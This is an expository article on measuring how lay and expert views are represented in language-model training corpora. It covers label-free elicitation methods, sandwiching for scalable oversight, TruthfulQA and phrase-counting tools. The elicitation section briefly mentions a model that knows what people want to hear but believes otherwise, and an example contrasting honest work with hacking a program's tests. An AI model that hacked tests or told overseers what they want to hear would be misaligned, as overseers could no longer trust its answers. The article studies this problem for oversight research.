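# Measuring how strongly popular and expert views are represented in a language model's training text

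## Why testers use questions on which the public and experts disagree

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text to predict how a passage will continue. That text contains conflicting answers to many questions. For instance, some people have written that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis, and doctors have written that it does not. The *lay view* of a question is the answer most of the public gives, and the *expert view* is the answer most specialists give. Researchers who want to get true answers from a model without telling it which answers are true look for questions where the two views differ, because the popular answer to those questions is wrong and the model may have learned the right one. How well such a question works as a test depends partly on how strongly each view is represented in the text the model learned from, which opinion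 surveys do not measure.

### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. It learns from a body of text called its *training corpus*, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. In a January 2026 post, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues give the example of a Llama model (from Meta's family of openly downloadable models), which continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If the prompt ends with a stray space, the model continues with a distance in kilometres instead. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so a free-standing space in its training corpus mostly comes before a number. The model's prediction therefore depends on patterns in the corpus, including some that are unrelated to France.

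Researchers usually work with the logarithm of a probability, the *log-probability*. A certainty has a log-probability of 0, a probability of one half has about −0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred has about −4.6. The probability of a whole sentence is a product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn that product into a more convenient sum.

A *base model* has had only this prediction training. A *post-trained model* is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant, typically using examples and ratings from people.

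### When the supervisors know less than the model

Much of machine learning relies on labels, which are correct answers attached to examples. *The New Associationism* (2026) illustrates this with a set of images, each labelled "cat" or "non-cat". Training adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels. This works as long as the people who supply the labels can recognize a cat.

On harder questions, people may not be able to tell which answers are correct, and then their mistakes go into the training. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wrote that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat human errors, and a model trained to please human raters may make errors the raters can't detect. They expected that making models larger would not be enough to fix this, because the problem lies in what the training rewards.

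*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) describes one way a model trained on human writing could give better answers than the people who wrote it. People can answer every concrete case correctly from experience and still have a poor conscious grasp of the pattern behind their answers. A model trained on enough of those answers can learn the pattern, and then do better than those people on abstract questions about it.

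*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured case in which human labels failed to bring out an ability the model had. The task was to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time. A Llama model that had learned from the true labels reached about 80%, and the same kind of model scored well below that when it learned from the annotators' labels.

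*Label-free elicitation* means trying to get a model's best answers without human labels, by using consistency among its outputs or internal states.

### Two label-free methods

Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which works on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The researcher writes each question twice, as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. Subtracting the average of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and doing the same for "No", removes most of the trace of the two words themselves. A *probe*, a small formula that turns activations into a score between 0 and 1, then learns to make the following quantity as small as possible across all the questions:

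[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min{p(Yes), p(No)}²

The first term penalises scores that do not add up to one, the second penalises scores that do not clearly favour one side, and neither uses an answer key. The total penalty is 0.01 for scores of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for scores of 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for scores of 0.9 and 0.9.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the true labels. However, the formula does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and took the better result.

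*Internal coherence maximization*, the method of Wen and colleagues, searches for a good set of labels without using the model's activations. The researcher supplies a set of claims, and an algorithm looks for the assignment of True and False that maximises a score, U = α·P − I. For each claim, the algorithm shows the model all the other claims with their current labels and takes the log-probability the model gives to that claim's label. P is the sum of these log-probabilities. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem both marked True, and α sets the balance between P and I. Without I, the algorithm could make every label easy to predict by marking everything True. Trying every possible labelling would take too long, so the search starts from about eight random labels and changes one at a time. It fixes contradictions as they arise and keeps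 changes that raise the score, though early on it sometimes keeps one that lowers it.

Wen and colleagues give a small example with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The claims can be labelled in four ways without contradiction. One labelling marks the claims favouring honesty and correct code as true, one marks those favouring lying and hacking as true, and two are mixed. The mixed labellings score lower on P because their labels do not predict one another well. The model's understanding of the word "harmless", which it learned from text, decides between the other two.

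The method therefore finds only concepts that the model already associates with the task. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. This concept lacked *salience*, the usual term for how readily a label-free method picks up a feature of the data from a model.

### A popular error can be consistent too

Both scores are higher for more coherent sets of answers, and neither depends on whether the answers are true. Using them to find the truth assumes that the true answers will form the most coherent set.

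Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss formula for contrast-consistent search does not support this assumption. A probe can score "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0 when a question has some yes-or-no property, and the other way round when it does not. Whatever the property, the two scores add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero. The property could just as well be "most people would answer yes" as "the true answer is yes". The proof shows only that such probes exist, and which one the training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

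Farquhar and colleagues added a line to each of a set of film reviews saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The prompt also said that Alice was an expert and that everyone agreed with her. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive or negative. This is suggestive, but an opinion written into every prompt is much more conspicuous than a belief the model absorbed during training.

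The same reasoning seems to apply to internal coherence maximization. The algorithm can label a list of health claims according to what doctors say or what people commonly say. In both cases, each label helps to predict the rest, and the labels need not contradict each other. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) deliberately uses this flexibility, running the algorithm to fill in a survey as a given persona would. The researchers want the persona's opinions, but someone looking for the truth could also get a coherent set of opinions instead.

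Shrivastava and colleagues found that simple techniques came close to the accuracy of training on true labels on some standard datasets, but cautioned that these techniques may still fail in real use, where "some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong". They called for harder datasets that capture this problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) listed human beliefs first among the features that might be more salient than truth. They tested data with other kinds of salient features and found no method reliable. A participant in the online discussion of *Unsupervised elicitation of language models* had earlier said that the most important case is one where an AI knows very well what people want to hear and believes something else.

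### The public as a stand-in for humanity

Researchers can't directly test whether a model knows something that no human knows, because no human could mark its answer. They need a substitute test for which someone knows the correct answers.

Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching* in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) built a research programme around it. The method uses a model that is more capable at some task than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and researchers use the experts' knowledge to judge how well they did. The non-experts are in the position that all of humanity would be in with a superhuman system.

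Testers can apply the same idea to label-free elicitation by using questions on which the public and experts disagree. The tester gathers questions, runs the method without showing it any answers, and only then compares the results with the expert view. The lay view stands in for a human error that a future supervisor would be unable to recognize. Questions on which everyone agrees are of little use for this. Suppose a testbed (a set of questions with known answers on which researchers try a method) has 100 questions, and the public is right on 90 of them. A method that merely reports popular opinion will score 90%, which looks like success, even though it gets all ten of the other questions wrong.

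Questions on which the public and experts disagree are an imperfect substitute for questions beyond expert knowledge. Experts publish, so a model's training text probably contains their view many times, but it would not contain a superhuman discovery. A method might therefore pass the test by finding what experts write and still not help with questions that experts can't answer. Failing would be more informative than passing, because a method that picks the popular error when the right answer is in print can hardly be trusted when it isn't.

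### TruthfulQA and falsehoods learned by imitation

The best-known collection of such questions, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), is older than both methods. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, written to test whether models repeat human misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

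Lin and colleagues called such an answer an *imitative falsehood*, defined as a false answer that is likely under the model's training distribution, meaning the kind of text it learned to predict. Larger models predict text better, so the definition implies, unusually, that they should be less truthful on these questions, and they were. In one family (GPT-Neo/J), the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant. These models date from 2021 or earlier, and the figures now matter mainly for the argument that Lin and colleagues based on them.

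Another possible explanation was that the models gave wrong answers because the questions were oddly worded. Lin and colleagues had tested questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437, and then used that experience to write another 380. This process could have favoured questions with confusing wording. Three checks count against that explanation. Larger versions of GPT-Neo/J also did worse than smaller ones, although nobody had filtered the questions against that model. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the questions also barely changed the scores.

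This is reasonable evidence that the errors came from what the models had learned, but it is only indirect evidence about the training text, because Lin and colleagues did not count how often each false answer is stated as true there. They wrote that models are likely to repeat false claims that people often state, and that they "believe" TruthfulQA tests for many such claims. They also had little evidence of what the public believes. They set out to write questions that "some humans would answer falsely" but ran no survey to find out how many would, and their 94% figure comes from a single participant with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question.

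Later results on the benchmark do not fill the gap. Internal coherence maximization labelled TruthfulQA answers with 90.9% accuracy using a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, against 92.0% for training on the true labels and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. This accuracy may not show that the method avoids marking popular errors True, because Shrivastava and colleagues found that its consistency rule may leak answers. For some questions every listed answer is false, and the rule as applied forces them all to share one label, so a model that identifies one as false labels the rest correctly without having to assess them. They also had trouble reproducing the method on two other datasets; on one, accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

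A method can also score well by spotting denials if true answers tend to deny things ("No, ostriches do not bury their heads") and false ones tend to assert them. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) is an effort to remove such superficial cues from truthfulness benchmarks, and its instructions for writing false answers fix the number of negating words.

Even without these flaws, the 90.9% would be hard to interpret. The Llama models' training corpus is not open to outside researchers, so nobody outside Meta can check whether the false answers were ever the common ones in it. The method may have resisted a popular error, or the error may have been popular among people but mostly corrected in the text. A model learns from what people wrote, and those who hold a mistaken belief may seldom write about it, while those who do write about it may be debunking it. Opinion polls give a tester evidence of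 a gap between public and expert views among people, but the imitation hypothesis is about a gap in text. This leaves open which gap a test of label-free elicitation needs.

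## Share of people, share of text and share of model answers

Suppose a question has two common answers, the lay view A and the expert view B. Three quantities could describe how widespread A is.

The *share of people* who hold A is the fraction of some population that would give A as their answer. Researchers estimate it with surveys, and the result depends on whom they survey. The *survey gap* is the difference between the share of the public and the share of experts who hold a view. If 70% of the public and 5% of doctors thought that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis (invented figures), the survey gap for that view would be 65 percentage points.

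The *text share* of A is the fraction of training text that asserts A, out of all the training text that asserts some answer to the question. A passage *asserts* a view if it presents the view as true, and only *mentions* it if it quotes, reports or denies it. "My grandmother swore that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, but it doesn't" mentions the lay view and asserts the expert view. Simple phrase counts tend to miss this distinction. The *text gap* is the difference between the text shares of the lay view and the expert view.

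The *share of model answers* that give A is how often a model produces A when someone asks. For a base model, this could be the probability it gives to continuations that express A, and for a post-trained model, it could be the frequency of A over many repeated questions. The share can change with the wording of the prompt.

Researchers sometimes use one of these shares as a stand-in for another. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, tested whether the share of model answers can stand in for the share of people. They asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements that 2,046 people had rated. They treated a 90% probability of a model answering "yes" as 90% of an imaginary population agreeing. They then scored each statement by how much agreement it produced in the imaginary population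 and in the real one. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at most 0.43, while the human ratings had a reliability of 0.60.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked the models whether most other people would agree. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, disagreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. On average, models gave different answers to the two questions about 10% of the time. A model can therefore predict a popular belief without giving it as its own answer.

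### A formula linking people to text

Suppose N people each hold one of the two views. Let b(A) be the share of them who hold A, and v(A) the average amount of text that each holder of A writes asserting it, with people who write nothing counting as zero. Together, the holders of A write N·b(A)·v(A), and the holders of B write N·b(B)·v(B). Dividing the first amount by the total cancels N:

text share of A = b(A)v(A) / [b(A)v(A) + b(B)v(B)]

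If both groups write the same amount per person, each view's share of the text equals its share of people. But if 70% of people hold the lay view and each holder of the expert view writes five times as much, the lay view gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 units of text and the expert view gets 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The lay text share is then 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, so the view most people hold is in the minority in the text, with a text gap of −36 points.

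The ratio of lay text to expert text is the ratio of people who hold the lay view to people who hold the expert view, multiplied by the ratio of how much each group writes per person. If 70% of people hold the lay view, the others must write more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as much per person for expert text to outweigh lay text. The threshold is about 1.2 times if 55% hold the lay view, and nine times if 90% do.

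The formula is only an accounting identity, and it assumes that people assert the view they hold. Surveys can supply b, but v is much harder to measure because that requires linking people's opinions to their writing.

### A few people write most of the posts

Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019) made that connection for one platform. Researchers surveyed 2,427 US adults with public Twitter accounts and collected the 1.1 million tweets these people posted over a year from June 2018. Just 10% of the users wrote 97% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. People with strong opinions of President Trump were among the most prolific:

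| | Strongly disapproved of Trump | Strongly approved of Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the US public | 48% | 29% |
| Share of Twitter users | 55% | 15% |
| Share of all tweets | 80% | 11% |
| Share of tweets mentioning national politics | 72% | 25% |

Among people who strongly approved or strongly disapproved, the disapprovers were 62% of the people and wrote 74% of the group's political tweets. By the formula, they wrote about 1.7 times as much political text per member of the public as strong approvers did. For tweets on all topics, the ratio was about 4.4.

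The political imbalance came from who used Twitter. Strong approvers wrote more political tweets per user than strong disapprovers, but far fewer of them used the platform. The age imbalance depended on the topic. People aged 65 and over were 8% of users and wrote 10% of all tweets, but they wrote 33% of political tweets. An estimate of v for one topic may therefore be badly wrong for another.

These figures are close to what the formula needs, but Pew Research Center did not sort the tweets by the view they expressed. A tweet by someone who disapproved of Trump might only have encouraged people to vote. The figures measure how much text each group wrote, and the share of text expressing each opinion could be different.

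Other platforms are similarly uneven. Pew Research Center (2024) found that the most active quarter of US adults on TikTok made 98% of that group's public videos, and that about half had never posted one. This can mislead people who judge the public by what they see online. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) found large overestimates in three studies with 1,090 participants. Participants thought that 43% of Reddit users posted severely toxic comments and that 47% of Facebook users shared false news, when the true figures were between 3% and 8.5% (Hedrih, 2026, *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online behavior*).

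### Institutions publish in bulk

Ministries, newspapers and companies also write a great deal, but they do not answer opinion surveys. The formula must therefore include an extra term for the amount of text they write expressing each view, which may be unrelated to how many people agree with it.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much of this text comes from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They listed these outlets' web addresses and extracted every matching page from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open training corpora. Both corpora are built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected in repeated crawls. After dropping countries and languages with few pages, they had 118 million left.

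State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. In English the share was 0.2% to 0.6%, depending on the date of the sweep. Uyghur has only about 166,000 pages in the corpus, so a few busy outlets can supply a large part of it. State media here includes editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC. About 59% of the Uyghur state-media pages came from outlets that Li and colleagues classed as state-controlled.

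These percentages are shares of all pages, most of which have nothing to do with any particular dispute. The imbalance on a single question can be much larger. Li and colleagues compared English-language articles from state-controlled outlets, 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. They grouped the factual statements in these articles by topic. Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements in most of the ten topics related to Crimea. They wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. The numbers of articles in the countries' own languages were much closer, at 31,000 in Russian and 17,951 in Ukrainian.

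This comparison leaves out private media and everyone else who writes about Crimea, so it does not measure the text share of either position. But it shows that a government can change the balance of text on a question by publishing in English, even if no one changes their mind.

### Writers leave out what everyone knows

People rarely write down what their readers already know. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme used the term *reporting bias* for the resulting difference between how often things happen and how often text describes them. They looked up phrases in a dataset based on about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared about 369,000 times and "was on time" about 24,000 times. The United States had 83 plane crashes and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes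 in 2006, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

Gordon and Van Durme gave two reasons. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that when people communicate, they say as much as necessary and no more, so they leave out what the listener can already assume. People also prefer to write about things that interest their readers.

Both reasons seem to apply to beliefs as well as events. Someone who assumes everybody knows that reading in dim light ruins your eyes has little reason to write an article about it, while an eye doctor who thinks most people are wrong about this has a good reason to write one. A belief could therefore have a low v(A) because it is very popular. This is an inference, since Gordon and Van Durme compared text with the world and not with opinion surveys.

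Writers can convey a belief by taking it for granted, without stating it outright. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of "Both my legs hurt", which implies that people normally have two legs. Similarly, a parent who writes "turn the light on or you'll ruin your eyes" presents the lay view as true. This is an assertion under the definition above, but a search for explicit statements about dim light and eyesight would probably miss it.

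A model does not necessarily copy what writers choose to emphasise. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) reports that "green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana" in Google Books, but that very large models of the time were starting to overcome this bias when judging typical colours. For models that learn from captioned images, however, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that more data and larger models did not fix the reasoning failures it traced to reporting bias, though it notes that the trend might not hold at much larger scales. A tester therefore can't work out the share of model answers from the share of text alone.

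### People write about myths to refute them

People who reject a well-known myth have a reason to write about it. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) looked at medical claims in Dolma, an open training corpus. Among the sampled documents that took a side, 4% supported the claim that vaccines contain microchips, 13% supported a link between 5G and COVID, and 31% supported a link between vaccines and autism. But 61% supported a link between fluoride and cancer, perhaps because fewer people bother to refute a less notorious claim.

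The balance also depends on where people are writing. *COVID-19 and the 5G Conspiracy Theory* classified 233 tweets and found that 81 linked 5G to COVID, 75 denounced the theory and 77 took no side. Of the tweets that took a side, 52% supported the link, four times the share in Dolma. Part of this difference may arise because the sample left out tweets that replied to or mentioned another user, and people would often correct a believer in a reply.

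Arif, Al-Jefri and colleagues (2018) sampled ordinary web pages on the claim that vaccines cause autism in *Fake News or Weak Science?*. They searched for "autism" and "vaccines" on eight versions of Google and classified up to 200 results from each. The share of pages with a negative view of vaccines ranged from 7.5% in Arabic to 24.2% in Portuguese. Many pages named celebrities who had supported the claim, but most of these pages described the anti-vaccine movement and were favourable or neutral towards vaccines. Counting how often "autism" or a celebrity's name appears near "vaccine" would therefore have overstated support for the claim.

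Some of these myths, such as microchips in vaccines, were probably never majority beliefs. The figures are good evidence that refutations can outnumber assertions, but they do not show that this happens when most of the public holds the belief.

### What corpus builders keep

Only some of what people write ends up in a training corpus. Suppose 70% of people hold the lay view, 30% hold the expert view, and everyone writes the same amount. If the corpus builders keep 10% of the text asserting the lay view and 30% of the text asserting the expert view, the lay view makes up only 44% of the text they keep.

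Builders often use a *quality filter*, a program that scores pages and discards the low-scoring ones. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reconstructed the filter for Google's PaLM model. It trained a classifier on 250,000 samples from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText (a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to) and 250,000 ordinary pages from Common Crawl. The classifier gives high scores to pages that resemble the first group. Filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

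Quality filters are trained to recognise text that resembles good sources, but they do not check whether its claims are true, so they do not necessarily favour the expert view. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters left most toxic content in place. A well-written article that repeats a medical myth might pass just as easily.

Filtering may also have little overall effect. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared differently filtered corpora and found an average correlation of 0.96 in their political content. However, the correlation could be high even if filtering changed the balance between two views. If a filter doubled the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents on every topic, the pattern across topics would look much the same. In the datasets studied, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones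 by between 1.6 and 6.2 to one, making up 62% to 86% of the documents that leaned either way.

Search engines show more clearly how much selection can matter, because they choose from roughly the same web. Ghezzi, Bannister and colleagues (2020), in *Online Information of Vaccines*, searched for "vaccines autism" in English and classified the first 30 pages from each engine. None of the pages from Google.com was against vaccines, compared with 7 from Bing and 16 from Mojeek, a smaller engine.

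Publishers also influence the selection by blocking the programs that collect web pages. Among the English state-media pages that Li and colleagues found, the share from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the sharp rise after 2024 to publishers opting out. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Part of the long-term rise comes from applying 2025 classifications to every year, but with 2022 classifications the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

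### The unit can change the winner

A text share also depends on what is counted. Suppose 60 blog and forum posts on 30 websites assert the lay view, at 200 tokens each, and 40 articles on 8 medical websites assert the expert view, at 500 tokens each. The developer trusts the medical websites more, so it trains the model on their articles three times and on everything else once.

| Unit | Lay view | Expert view | Lay text share |
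|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Tokens | 12,000 | 20,000 | 38% |
| Distinct websites | 30 | 8 | 79% |
| Tokens × passes in training | 12,000 | 60,000 | 17% |

The majority changes with every row, although the text is the same throughout.

Something similar happens with real data. FineWeb's developers removed duplicate pages within each sweep of the web but not between sweeps, because models trained on the fully deduplicated version performed worse. A page that stays online can therefore appear many times. Of the 118 million state-media pages that Li and colleagues collected, 79 million (67%) were in the English corpus. When they kept only the latest copy from each web address, 58 million pages remained, of which 21 million (36%) were in the English corpus.

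Tokens multiplied by passes come closest to measuring what a model learned from, because training adjusts the model to predict each token every time it appears. But this measure counts all 500 tokens of an article even if only 20 are about the claim, and it counts the tenth identical copy of a page as much as the first, though the model probably learns less from it. Counting distinct websites avoids the problem of copies but gives a large medical reference site the same weight as a personal blog. Counting documents is a convenient compromise for someone who has to read or classify the text, but the view with the most documents may not be the one that took up most of the training.

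## Counting phrases in a training corpus

The simplest way to estimate how much of a corpus expresses a view is to count how often a phrase expressing that view occurs. Reading several trillion tokens for each phrase would take far too long, so search tools build an index of the corpus in advance.

### How a suffix array counts

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used a *suffix array*, which lists every position in a text in alphabetical order of what follows. Take the text "the eye and the brain and the ear", and number its words from 1 to 8:

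| Row | Position | Text from there to the end | Word before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | and the brain and the ear | eye |
| 2 | 6 | and the ear | brain |
| 3 | 5 | brain and the ear | the |
| 4 | 8 | ear | the |
| 5 | 2 | eye and the brain and the ear | the |
| 6 | 4 | the brain and the ear | and |
| 7 | 7 | the ear | and |
| 8 | 1 | the eye and the brain and the ear | (none) |

The suffix array is the column of positions: 3, 6, 5, 8, 2, 4, 7, 1. Because the rows are in alphabetical order, all occurrences of a phrase are in neighbouring rows. To count "the", a program finds the first row that begins with it (row 6) and the last (row 8), which gives three occurrences. It finds each row by binary search. At each step, it checks the middle row, uses the alphabetical order to decide which half contains the target, and repeats the search in that half. A list of a trillion rows takes about 40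 steps.

Infini-gram sorts tokens instead of words. It stores two bytes for each token and five for its position, so an index of 1.4 trillion tokens takes up about 10 terabytes. Building one took about two days on a single large computer. Each entry in the index points to a place in the text, so a researcher can open the documents that contain the phrase.

### A smaller index

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a more compact structure called an FM-index, which is common in genetics. It keeps the last column of the table (the word before each position) and drops most of the positions. A program can reconstruct the whole text from that column, so the index doesn't need a separate copy. It saves more space by giving common characters shorter codes.

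The FM-index counts a phrase by matching it from right to left. For "and the", the program takes the rows that begin with "the" (6 to 8) and counts how many have "and" in the last column, which gives two. For a longer phrase, it repeats this step with the next word to the left. Infini-gram mini works with characters instead of words, and it stores only one of every 32 positions and calculates the others as needed. This makes the index about 7% of the size of a full suffix array, but searches are slower.

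Both tools are available online. The corpora in this table come from their documentation, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* and infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*:

| | infini-gram | infini-gram mini |
|---|---|---|
| Index size | 7 bytes per token | 0.44 times the size of the text |
| Time to count a short phrase | about 20 milliseconds or less | up to 0.4 seconds |
| Time to count a very long one | about the same | 8 to 25 seconds for 1,000 characters |
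| Largest corpora | OLMo 2 training data (4.6 trillion tokens), DCLM-baseline (4.3 trillion), Dolma (2.6 trillion) | DCLM-baseline (16.7 terabytes), seven monthly Common Crawl sweeps from 2025 (8 to 10.5 terabytes each) |
| Search for two phrases near each other | yes | impractical |

OLMo 2 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all the models' training data. DCLM-baseline is a filtered selection of pages from about ten years of Common Crawl.

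### Tracing answers and counting documents

A tester can also start from something a model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to find the parts of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in the model's training data. It keeps the parts that are long or contain rare tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues caution that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer and may not support it. If a model repeats a myth, for example, the matching documents could all be articles that refute it.

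In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues used Elasticsearch, a search engine whose index lists the documents that contain each word. This lets a researcher count documents as well as occurrences, so an article that repeats a myth ten times to refute it can count once. They also scanned ten entire corpora to count features such as duplicate pages and source websites.

### Ten invented sentences about the brain

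Many people believe we use only 10% of our brains, but neuroscientists reject this. Suppose a corpus consists of the ten invented sentences below, each from a different document. A tester searches for "only use 10% of our brains" to measure the lay view and "use all of our brains" to measure the expert view.

| | Invented sentence | Phrase found | View asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We only use 10% of our brains, so imagine what the rest could do. | lay | lay |
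| 2 | It is a myth that we only use 10% of our brains. | lay | expert |
| 3 | People say we only use 10% of our brains, but scans show otherwise. | lay | expert |
| 4 | If we only use 10% of our brains, why are most brain injuries so harmful? | lay | expert |
| 5 | No neurologist thinks that we only use 10% of our brains. | lay | expert |
| 6 | The film's poster said that we only use 10% of our brains. | lay | neither |
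| 7 | Most of your brain lies idle until you train it. | none | lay |
| 8 | Every part of the brain is active at some point in the day. | none | expert |
| 9 | In fact, we use all of our brains. | expert | expert |
| 10 | About 10% of the patients had a brain tumour. | none | neither |

The lay phrase occurs six times and the expert phrase once, so counting phrases gives the lay view a share of 6/7, or 86%. But only two sentences assert the lay view and six assert the expert view, so the lay view's text share is 2/8, or 25%. The phrase count gives a text gap of +71 points, when the true gap is −50.

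### Why the two counts differ

Most of the error in this example comes from sentences that deny or quote the lay view. People who refute a claim often repeat its wording. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, compared 1,826 hateful or false statements with replies that challenged them. The longest run of words shared by a reply and the original statement averaged 3.4 words. They also note that people writing informally online often omit quotation marks when repeating someone else's words. A tester could discard matches near words like "myth" or "no", but this would miss sentences 3 and 4, which reject the claim without using either word.

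Exact searches also miss paraphrases. A statement of the lay view could begin with "we", "you", "people" or "humans", continue with "only" or "just", contain "10%", "10 percent", "ten percent" or "ten per cent", and end with "brain" or "brains". These choices alone give 64 phrases, and none of them would find sentence 7. Infini-gram mini also treats "We" and "we" as different, and infini-gram finds a phrase only where it lines up with whole tokens.

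*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds phrases even when words are changed, added or missing. The tool represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and usually takes under 0.3 seconds to search 1.4 trillion tokens. In that corpus, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. An exact search for the first phrase would miss more than 99% of the combined total.

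However, the tool ranked "olympics silver medalist" as a closer match than "olympic gold medallist". Words with opposite or incompatible meanings often appear in similar contexts, so their lists of numbers can be similar. A search for "we use 10% of our brains" might therefore also return "we use 100% of our brains", which is the expert view. The tool compares individual words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it would probably miss sentence 7 as well.

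Myths also often have a slogan when their corrections do not. In the invented corpus, the lay phrase finds one of the two sentences that assert the lay view, while the expert phrase finds only one of the six that assert the expert view. The other five each make the point in different words, four of them by repeating the slogan. Comparing two phrase counts therefore partly measures how standard each side's wording is. This probably favours the lay view on most well-known myths, though some corrections also have stock wording, such as "vaccines do not cause autism".

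Duplicates can inflate a count. Elazar and colleagues found that over 60% of the documents in the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, were exact copies of another document in it. About half the documents in another corpus, RedPajama, were also duplicates. The Pile's developers deliberately repeated some sources so that models would see them more often. Removing exact copies does not completely solve the problem. C4, a corpus without exact duplicates, still contains groups of pages generated from a single template.

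Searching for two words near each other doesn't require an exact phrase, but it finds many passages that make no relevant claim, such as sentence 10. By default, infini-gram looks for the second term within 100 tokens of the first. If either term occurs more than 50,000 times, it checks only a random sample. According to its documentation, a search for "birds" and "oil" could return zero for this reason.

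Searching training data by keyword can mislead, as an example with images shows. In *What's In My Big Data?*, a talk about the same project as the corpus study, Elazar (2024) discussed the image generator Stable Diffusion, which seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance between occupations in its training images by 12.57%. The researchers had found those images by searching captions for the name of each occupation. About 60% of the captions also mentioned gender, mostly when the person's gender was not typical for the job, but the researchers' prompts to the model did not. When they used only captions that resembled the prompts and had no gender words, the figure fell to 4.35%, so much of the apparent exaggeration came from comparing the model's output with images whose captions were unlike the prompts.

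### What phrase counts can still show

Phrase searches are a fast way to find documents for a person or another model to label by stance. Of the six sentences in the invented corpus that contain the lay phrase, one asserts the lay view, four assert the expert view and one takes no side. The estimated lay share among those that take a side is 1/5, or 20%, close to the true 25%. The estimate is this close partly by luck, because searching for a slogan finds only documents that contain it. The more neutral search term "brain" would find all ten sentences, though in a real corpus it would find so many that the tester would have to label a sample.

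Phrase counts are also useful for comparing corpora, because many of the errors affect both similarly. The example searches in infini-gram mini's documentation found "University of Washington" 3,202,538 times in DCLM-baseline and 893,632 times in Common Crawl's January 2025 sweep. That is about 192,000 and 98,000 occurrences per terabyte, so the phrase is about twice as common in DCLM-baseline. The same comparison for a disputed claim would show how much more often a particular wording of it appears in one corpus, but the corpora could still differ in their balance of believers and debunkers.

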